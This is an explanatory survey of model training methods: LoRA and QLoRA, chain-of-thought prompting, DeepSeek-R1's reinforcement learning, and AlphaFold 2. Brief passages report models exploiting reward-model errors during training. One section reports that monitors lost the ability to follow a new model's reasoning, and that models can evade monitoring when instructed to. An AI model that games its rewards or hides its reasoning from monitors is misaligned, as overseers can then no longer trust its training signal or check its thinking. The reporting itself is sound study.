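*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that training on human preferences makes models helpful and safe, while verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as software tests, have become the main method for training reasoning models and agents. *What Broke & Why* also separates the two, placing preference training after training on demonstrations and before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

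Humans also provide a smaller share of the feedback than they once did. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move from human labels towards AI-generated ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, uses no new human labels in its RLHF stage. It takes prompts from an older public dataset and scores answers with an existing open reward model, subtracting a penalty for length. Developers of frontier models may work differently, since they can collect fresh feedback from their own users.

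Some tasks, such as judging which research idea is more promising, have no answer that can be checked automatically. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a preference model on how research communities received different work, and uses the model's comparisons as the reward. Another option is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on how well that model judges.

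## How does LoRA make adaptation cheap?

Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took little computation compared with pretraining. Memory was the bigger obstacle, because training all the parameters of a large model takes several times as much memory as running it, and few people had that many GPUs. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of the extra memory use by freezing the model and training small matrices beside the large ones.

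### What full fine-tuning costs in memory

A model usually takes 2 bytes per parameter to run. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted what the standard training method needs:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
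| Total | 16 |

Adam, the usual optimizer, uses the two averages to set the size of each parameter's next step. The precise copy is needed because many steps are too small to change a parameter stored in 2 bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count.

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, therefore takes 3 GB to store but 24 GB to train. The program also has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, which take another 60 GB for 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, or 8 GB if the program recomputes most of them as needed. At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3 would need 2.8 TB, the memory of 88 GPUs with 32 GB each. Each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 is also a complete 350 GB model.

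### What rank means

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows from which you can make all the others by scaling and adding. In a matrix with the rows (2, 1, 3), (4, 2, 6) and (6, 3, 9), the second row is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so the rank is 1. You can store this matrix as one row, (2, 1, 3), and three multipliers, (1, 2, 3), which takes six numbers instead of nine. The saving grows with size. A rank-1 matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

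The weight matrices of a pretrained model typically have full rank. Hu, Shen and colleagues suggested in *LoRA* (2021) that the change fine-tuning makes to them has a low rank. Earlier researchers had found that pretrained models can learn a task even when their parameters can move in only a limited number of random directions.

### Training two small matrices

For a weight matrix W and an input vector x, a layer with LoRA computes

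h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

where r is the chosen rank and α is a constant that scales the change. With vectors of length 4,096 and r = 8, the method works like this:

1. The program freezes W.
2. It adds a matrix A, which shrinks the input from 4,096 numbers to 8, and a matrix B, which expands those 8 back to 4,096.
3. It fills A with random values and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so the model starts out unchanged. If both matrices were zero, neither would get a gradient and training could never begin.
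4. Training adjusts only A and B.
5. After training, the program can add (α/r) · BA to W and discard the two small matrices.

W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million values. A and B together have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, fully fine-tuning this matrix takes 268 MB of memory. LoRA takes 34 MB to store the frozen weights and about 1 MB to train A and B.

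The saving in computation is smaller. LoRA skips the gradient of W, which accounts for a third of the work in the 6ND rule, but the error signal still has to travel back through the frozen weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the total at slightly more than two-thirds of the operations in full fine-tuning.

Merging the matrices in step 5 distinguishes LoRA from an earlier method called adapters. Adapters are small extra layers inserted into the network, which have to run in sequence with the existing layers. In Hu and colleagues' test on a version of GPT-2, adapters added 21 to 30 percent to the running time for a single short text. A merged LoRA model runs as fast as the original. Developers can also leave the matrices unmerged, so that one server holds a single copy of the model and many small LoRA files for different customers.

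### GPT-3 with 4.7 million trained parameters

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3 using MNLI, WikiSQL (turning questions into database queries), and SAMSum (summarizing chats, scored by word overlap with a human summary).

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Only the added constants (biases) | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
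| Adapters | 40.1 million | 73.2 | 91.5 | 53.2 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

The smaller LoRA version has rank 1 and changes only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Raising the rank to 64 improved the WikiSQL score only from 73.4 to 73.5. Hu and colleagues didn't expect such small ranks to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language missing from the pretraining text.

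LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and each GPU processed about a third more tokens per second. Memory fell about threefold rather than eightfold because the full fine-tuning setup used only about 7 bytes per parameter. At rank 4, a finished adaptation needed 35 MB of storage instead of 350 GB. A company with 100 customized versions of GPT-3 could store them in 354 GB instead of 35 TB.

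The accuracy results are less convincing than the memory results. On WikiSQL, the differences between LoRA and full fine-tuning are within the usual variation between runs. On MNLI, training the biases alone also beat full fine-tuning, which suggests that the full fine-tuning run was poorly tuned. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 study that used the same training procedure for both methods and repeated each run 10 to 20 times. In that study, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

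### QLoRA and the single GPU

LoRA still has to hold the frozen model in memory, which takes 130 GB for Meta's openly released LLaMA 65B at 2 bytes per parameter. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Rounding this coarse would erase the small weight changes made in ordinary training, but LoRA never updates these weights. The small matrices it trains stay at 16 bits.

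A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block by its largest value, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Weights mostly cluster around zero, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the levels closer together there. Storing a scaling constant for each block adds half a bit per weight. Compressing the constants reduces this to 0.127 bits and saves about 3 GB on the 65B model. When the GPU runs out of space, the program temporarily moves Adam's averages to the computer's main memory. For each multiplication, it converts the weights it needs back to 16 bits.

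Full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B required more than 780 GB of GPU memory, or at least 17 GPUs with 48 GB each. QLoRA fine-tuned the same model on one such GPU in 24 hours, and a 33B model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card in less than 12 hours.

Compression did little harm in Dettmers and colleagues' tests. Models from 7B to 65B averaged 53.1 percent on MMLU with QLoRA and 53.0 percent with 16-bit LoRA. But the team compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, because fully fine-tuning larger ones required more than one server. Their 65B results therefore show that QLoRA matches LoRA, but not whether either matches full fine-tuning at that size.

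### Where LoRA falls short

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues used harder tasks. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, either by continuing its pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or by fine-tuning it on questions with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

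| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Questions and answers, code | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Questions and answers, mathematics | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion. When trained on questions and answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning, but for code it did so only at a rank far above the usual settings, and at rank 16 it scored 35.8 percent.

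The weight changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. Hu and colleagues' hypothesis is therefore wrong about full fine-tuning on these tasks. LoRA can still succeed if a different, lower-rank change works equally well.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods change a model's weight matrices differently, even when the resulting models score equally. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which can be ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning left the strongest pieces nearly unchanged, but after LoRA some of the strongest were unlike any in the original matrix. The paper calls these intruder dimensions.

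LoRA usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning does. After Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned models on code, a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9 percent on three tests of common sense and science, compared with 41.4 percent for the fully fine-tuned model, though the LoRA model had also learned less about code. Shuttleworth and colleagues traced the forgetting that does occur with LoRA largely to the intruder dimensions. Weakening these dimensions after training restored much of the model's ability to predict ordinary text and barely affected its performance on the new task. When they trained a model on several tasks in a row, the intruder dimensions accumulated, and the model tended to forget earlier tasks more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

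### When the two methods match

Thinking Machines tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that it learns as well as full fine-tuning under two conditions. The first is that LoRA must be applied to all the layers, especially the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. In Thinking Machines' comparison, LoRA on attention alone did worse than on the feed-forward networks alone, though both setups trained about 0.25 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues had also needed to apply LoRA to every layer to match full fine-tuning.

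The second condition is that the small matrices must have enough capacity to store what the model learns from the data. A token of text carries roughly 1 bit of information that the model can't already predict, and a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Biderman and colleagues' 20 billion tokens therefore contain up to 20 billion bits. A rank-256 LoRA for a model of this size has about 0.7 billion parameters, enough for only 1.4 billion bits, and it fell behind as expected. The estimate works less well for their code questions, which totaled only 73 million tokens. A rank-64 LoRA should have had ample capacity for them, but it scored well below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet forecast accurately when LoRA will fall short.

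Even when both conditions hold, performance sometimes drops more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning when each training step covers many examples, and raising the rank doesn't help. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same learning rate is unfair to one of them.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity because, in the usual algorithms, the reward for each response provides only about 1 bit of information, regardless of the response's length. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 LoRA for this model has 3 million parameters, and it performed as well as full fine-tuning.

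### Tests from 2026

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. The researchers work at Baseten, a company that adapts models for customers, and they tested nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning while training 3 to 13 percent of the parameters. LoRA's disadvantage was small, at least for datasets of 5,000 examples.

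LoRA's performance in reinforcement learning is more disputed. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that high-rank LoRA can suddenly collapse when reinforcement learning starts directly from a pretrained model, a failure Thinking Machines had not seen. It attributes the disagreement to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule rather than to a particular rank. *What Broke & Why* found that, in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

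Researchers have also proposed many variants meant to improve on LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods with carefully tuned learning rates, and the original often matched or beat the newer ones. Better tuning accounted for much of the apparent progress, as it had with BERT's rivals in 2019.

### Wider access and greater capability

LoRA let many more people adapt large models, but it did little to improve the best models. Results from Dettmers and colleagues illustrate this. They used QLoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 65B on different datasets, tested the resulting models on MMLU, and had GPT-4 grade their answers to 80 chat prompts relative to ChatGPT's.

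| Version of LLaMA 65B | MMLU | Chat score, relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.4 | – |
| Guanaco (volunteers' conversations) | 62.2 | 99.3% |
| Alpaca (model-written instructions) | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| FLAN v2 (a collection of language tasks) | 63.9 | 48.4% |

The chat scores are rough, with a margin of about 4 points, but they differ widely, while the exam scores hardly change. Fine-tuning made LLaMA a much better chatbot but added little to its knowledge. Small models could gain more on exams. For example, fine-tuning on FLAN v2 raised the 7B model's MMLU score from 35.1 to 44.5. All of this fine-tuning started from models that someone else had already paid to pretrain.

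A company with thousands of GPUs can fine-tune all of a model's parameters. At best, LoRA gives it the same result with a third less computation, and for InstructGPT that saving would have equaled less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining. The saving matters more now that developers spend more on reinforcement learning, but according to *Structure Over Scale*, DeepSeek used full fine-tuning throughout its reasoning training.

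People with less money often can't train models without LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the results of the Thinking Machines article of the same name with free software on a small budget.

Wider access may also improve frontier models indirectly, because more people can run experiments. Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington trained more than 1,000 models with QLoRA and found that 9,000 examples from volunteers' conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2.

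## Why does step-by-step reasoning help?

In 2022, researchers at Google showed that prompting a large model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer could triple its score on school mathematics problems without further training. Developers later trained models to write such steps at length. These reasoning models help explain how OpenAI kept improving its products while its pretraining loss stayed almost flat.

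### What a single pass can't do

A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, however hard the question is. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, needs about 1.1 trillion operations per token, or two per parameter. The model also processes the tokens of the question, but they go through the same fixed stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one below it. If the model has to answer immediately, it has to compute the whole solution in one pass through those layers.

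A model makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so a 40-token solution gives it 40 more passes of computation. The written steps also serve as working memory. Inside the network, results only move upward from layer to layer, so the lower layers can't use a result computed near the top. Once the model writes that result as a token, the next pass reads it at the bottom layer like any other part of the text.

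Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt called for an immediate answer, the model wrote 27. When the prompt called for steps, it did this:

1. It restated that the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20.
2. It wrote 23 − 20 = 3. This took one subtraction, and the 3 was now part of the text.
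3. It wrote 3 + 6 = 9, which took one addition, and gave 9 as the answer.

Before it writes the first token of a direct answer, the network has to select both operations, subtract, store the resulting 3 in its vectors and add the 6.

### Eight examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues placed eight questions with worked solutions in front of each new question. For comparison, they used the same eight questions with answers only. They did no extra training. These are the results on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

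| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The GPT-3 models in this test were probably InstructGPT versions. PaLM's 56.9 percent beat the previous record of 55 percent, which had required fine-tuning GPT-3 and training a second model of the same size to check its solutions.

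The smallest models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, though reasoning step by step tripled the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Researchers now routinely study reasoning in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the threshold must have depended on the 2022 models' training as well as their size.

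The benefit also depended on how many steps a problem required. PaLM scored 94.1 percent on single-operation problems with or without written steps, but on a set of multi-step problems, writing out the steps raised its score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

To find out why the steps helped, Wei and colleagues varied the prompt for the largest LaMDA model. The table includes MAWPS, a collection of easier word problems.

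| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 43.2% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| The answer, then the steps | 6.1% | 43.6% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4% | 50.1% |
| The steps, then the answer | 14.3% | 57.9% |

The dots gave the model extra computation but nowhere to record results, and they didn't help. This suggests that recording results matters more than the extra computation, although nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots. Writing only an equation helped on the easier problems, where the equation follows directly from the wording.

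Arithmetic slips were only a small part of the remaining errors. When Wei and colleagues added a calculator, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 percent. In a sample of 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, more than half showed serious failures to understand the problem or to reason coherently. LaMDA's score also varied with the examples it was given. It ranged from 11.1 to 17.6 percent with solutions by other writers, solutions in a terser style or different sample problems, but was always above the 6.5 percent it scored with direct answers.

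### Taking a vote

A model that writes a single chain of reasoning can make a mistake at any step and never recover. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had the model write 40 chains for each question and took the most common final answer. The chains differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

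Suppose 16 of 40 chains for the apple problem end in 9, another 8 end in 27, and the remaining 16 are spread over eight other answers. The vote picks 9, even though only 40 percent of the chains are right. Voting works when correct solutions agree and mistakes are spread over many answers, so it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent and LaMDA's from 17.1 to 27.7 percent. The much weaker UL2, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent. The method needs no training, but the model has to write 40 solutions instead of one. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or summaries.

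Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to the chains to which the model assigned higher probabilities. PaLM then scored 74.1 percent, almost the same as with a plain vote, because it gave nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Although PaLM could solve many problems, its probabilities were a poor guide to which solutions were right.

### Where steps add little

Even in the first experiments, writing out steps sometimes lowered scores. GPT-3's score on a set of common-sense questions fell from 79.5 to 73.5 percent. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and reviewed results from earlier papers. It found that steps gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models did almost equally well with and without steps, unless the question or the response contained an equals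 sign.

This fits the explanation based on memory and computation. Someone asked for a country's capital either knows it or doesn't, so intermediate results help little. For problems that a program can solve exactly, such as a system of equations, *To CoT or not to CoT?* found that giving the problem to a solver worked better than having the model write out the calculation. These findings are about prompting and don't show how much models can gain from being trained to reason.

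### From a prompt to a training target

Prompting can only draw out steps that a model already tends to write. Developers could fine-tune models on human solutions, but good solutions are expensive to collect. People also tend to leave out their checks and false starts, which a model might learn from.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the result. In mathematics and programming, software can do this by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. Scores from such automatic checks are called verifiable rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also lists valid proofs and simulator scores as sources of these rewards, and describes training on them as central to reasoning models since 2024.

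OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, brought reasoning models to wide attention. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in the journal Nature. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the pretrained version of its V3 model, without fine-tuning it on any worked solutions. Training repeated four steps:

1. The program presents a question and tells the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each in a marked section.
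2. The model writes 16 responses.
3. The program checks each response and gives one reward for a correct answer and another for the correct layout.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the parameters.

GRPO gives each response i an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less probable:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

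If a group of four responses receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training therefore favors the two correct responses. A rare success gets a larger advantage. If only one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong response gets about −0.26.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, usually trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the reward models' errors during long training. Gao and colleagues had measured similar over-optimization.

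### What R1-Zero and R1 gained

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million responses. It tested the model on the 2024 problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. The average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and using the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent.

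The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though no reward depended on length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and it used the word "wait" much more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the typical length jumped. Longer chains of reasoning seem to have contributed to the improvement.

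R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the final model, R1, by fine-tuning it on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning and added a reward for keeping to one language. The readable examples at first reduced the AIME score to 59.0 percent, but later stages raised it to 79.8 percent.

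R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, but much better as an assistant. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, R1 scored 87.6 percent and R1-Zero 24.7 percent. DeepSeek used preference-based reward models only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage, because the model started to exploit them if training continued longer. Worked examples in the prompt, the original way to elicit a chain of thought, consistently made R1 worse.

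### Does the training create new abilities?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions, but its base model, V3, had already been trained on many. DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have mostly selected useful ways of reasoning that the model had already learned.

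Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise the success rate for one attempt and lower it for many, as in this invented case with two problems:

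| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average, at least one success in 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 declined. On Minerva, a science and mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did, with 128 attempts at each. On AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

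Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found only small differences between six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. By contrast, fine-tuning a small model on solutions written by R1 let it solve problems that it previously couldn't solve even with the most attempts tested.

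*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and others, concluded instead that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves if the training is long and carefully controlled. This doesn't strictly contradict Yue and colleagues, who left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake the original. One of the programming models they tested had trained for only 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

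*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why ordinary training struggles to add abilities. The paper points out that if every response in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero. The model therefore learns nothing directly from problems it can't yet solve.

Training can also make a model lose the ability to solve problems it solves only occasionally. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that with a 1 percent success rate and groups of eight responses, 92 percent of groups contain no correct response. Training on easier problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share, so the rare solution can disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou proposes keeping the model close to its original behavior on such problems. In three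 training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, this produced better results than ordinary GRPO, both with one attempt per problem and with many.

Cai and colleagues added help from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they found 20 problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the version with teaching raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. A few good examples seem to have given reinforcement learning new ideas to build on, though those ideas came from the teacher.

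For small and medium-sized models, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view that standard training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. This evidence is less informative about frontier models, whose developers can train for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The success of later OpenAI models on open mathematical problems doesn't settle the question, because their pretraining had also improved.

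Better reliability can still make a large practical difference. A correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognize it. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 steps without an error, and at 99 percent per step the chance is 82 percent. So training that only made single steps more reliable could let a model finish tasks that had been practically impossible for it.

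### Can people trust the written steps?

The written steps are an incomplete record of the computation, and training that rewards only correct answers doesn't ensure that the steps can be checked or that they determine the answer (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well its monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*), but it says its evidence that such models can evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it instructed them to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass results through the same layers again without writing them down, and that safety experts fear other companies will take this approach further.

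## How did AlphaFold 2 predict protein structures?

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids. It uses attention, as language models do, but its designers built much of the network around what biologists already knew about proteins. In 2020 it won a blind prediction contest by a large margin, and training it took far less compute than training GPT-3.

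### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that affects what the protein does and which other molecules it binds. DNA sequencing has made it cheap to read the order of the amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). By 2021, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

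Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction methods every two years. The organizers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters are still solving or have recently solved but not published. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, entrants have three weeks to return their predictions.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the prediction over the real structure and compares the position of one carbon atom per amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimeter) of the right place, and averages the four results. If the percentages are 50, 75, 90 and 97, the score is 78.

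From the mid-1990s to 2016, predictions improved slowly, and methods still failed on difficult proteins (*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*). DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the CASP structure prediction competition in 2018. Its network predicted the distances between amino acids, and a separate step then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 had a completely new design and predicted the positions of the atoms directly.

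### Evidence from related proteins

Related proteins in different species usually fold into similar shapes even when their sequences differ. AlphaFold 2 searches databases for relatives of the target protein and lines up their sequences in a table called an alignment, with one row per protein and one column per position.

Suppose positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because they have opposite charges. A mutation that flips one charge would weaken the protein unless a second mutation flips the other. So if the two positions tend to change together across species, they are probably close in space, even though they are 68 places apart in the chain.

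Earlier programs looked for such pairs with fixed statistical formulas. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) instead hid parts of the alignment and trained the network to fill them in, much as BERT learns to fill in missing words. They trained it on known structures at the same time.

The network also keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions in the target protein. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two positions relate, including how far apart they are likely to be. The Evoformer, the main part of the network, has 48 blocks, and each one updates both tables. The network uses the alignment to update the pair table, which also influences which parts of the alignment the network attends to.

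### One triangle update

The entries in the pair table have to be compatible. If positions A and B are 6 Å apart and B and C are 7 Å apart, then A and C can't be more than 13 Å apart. Jumper and colleagues built this idea into an operation that uses two sides of a triangle to update the third. In simplified form, the update for A and C is

new z_AC = z_AC + g · Σ_B (a_AB · b_CB)

Here z_AC is one number from the table entry for A and C, a_AB and b_CB are numbers the network computes from the entries for the other two sides, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every possible third position B.

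In a simplified example, a protein has only three positions, A, B and C, and a value near 1 means that two positions are close together, while a value near 0 means that they are far apart. The alignment gives strong evidence that A is close to B (a_AB = 0.9) and that C is close to B (b_CB = 0.8), but little evidence that A is close to C (z_AC = 0.1). The update multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72, scales that by g = 0.5, and adds the resulting 0.36 to z_AC, which rises to 0.46. If C and B were far apart, with b_CB = 0, the product would be 0 and z_AC would stay at 0.1.

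In the real network, training determines what the numbers represent. The triangle updates make consistent distances easier to learn but don't guarantee them. A second version of the update uses attention. Networks with either version alone were highly accurate, and a network with both was more accurate.

### From tables to atoms

The structure module converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It represents the backbone of each amino acid as a rigid triangle of three atoms and starts with all the triangles at the same point, facing the same way. Over eight rounds it moves and turns each one, using a form of attention that accounts for their current positions and gives the same result however the whole protein is rotated. The triangles can temporarily separate from their neighbors in the chain, so the network can correct one region without moving everything attached to it.

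The program then feeds the result back into the network and runs everything again, for four passes in total, a process called recycling. For one protein in the contest, the right shape appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a difficult protein from the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, the network kept rearranging the structure until almost the end.

The network also estimates its own accuracy at each position, and Jumper and colleagues used these estimates to create more training data:

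1. They trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.
2. They used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences and kept the confident predictions.
3. They trained a new network from scratch, taking 75 percent of its examples from these predictions and 25 percent from experiments. The new network saw cropped proteins and fewer relatives, so it couldn't easily reproduce the old network's answers.

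Training one network took about 11 days on 64 TPU chips (128 cores), the same number of chips Google used to train BERT-large. Even at full speed, the chips would have done fewer than 10²² operations in that time. Training GPT-3 took more than 30 times as many. DeepMind trained five networks for the final system and used the prediction with the highest confidence for each protein.

### The 2020 contest

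According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS at CASP14 was 92.4, which is in the range of experimental structures. The errors below exclude the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein.

| | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT_TS on the hardest proteins | usually above 80 | below 60 |

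A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated.

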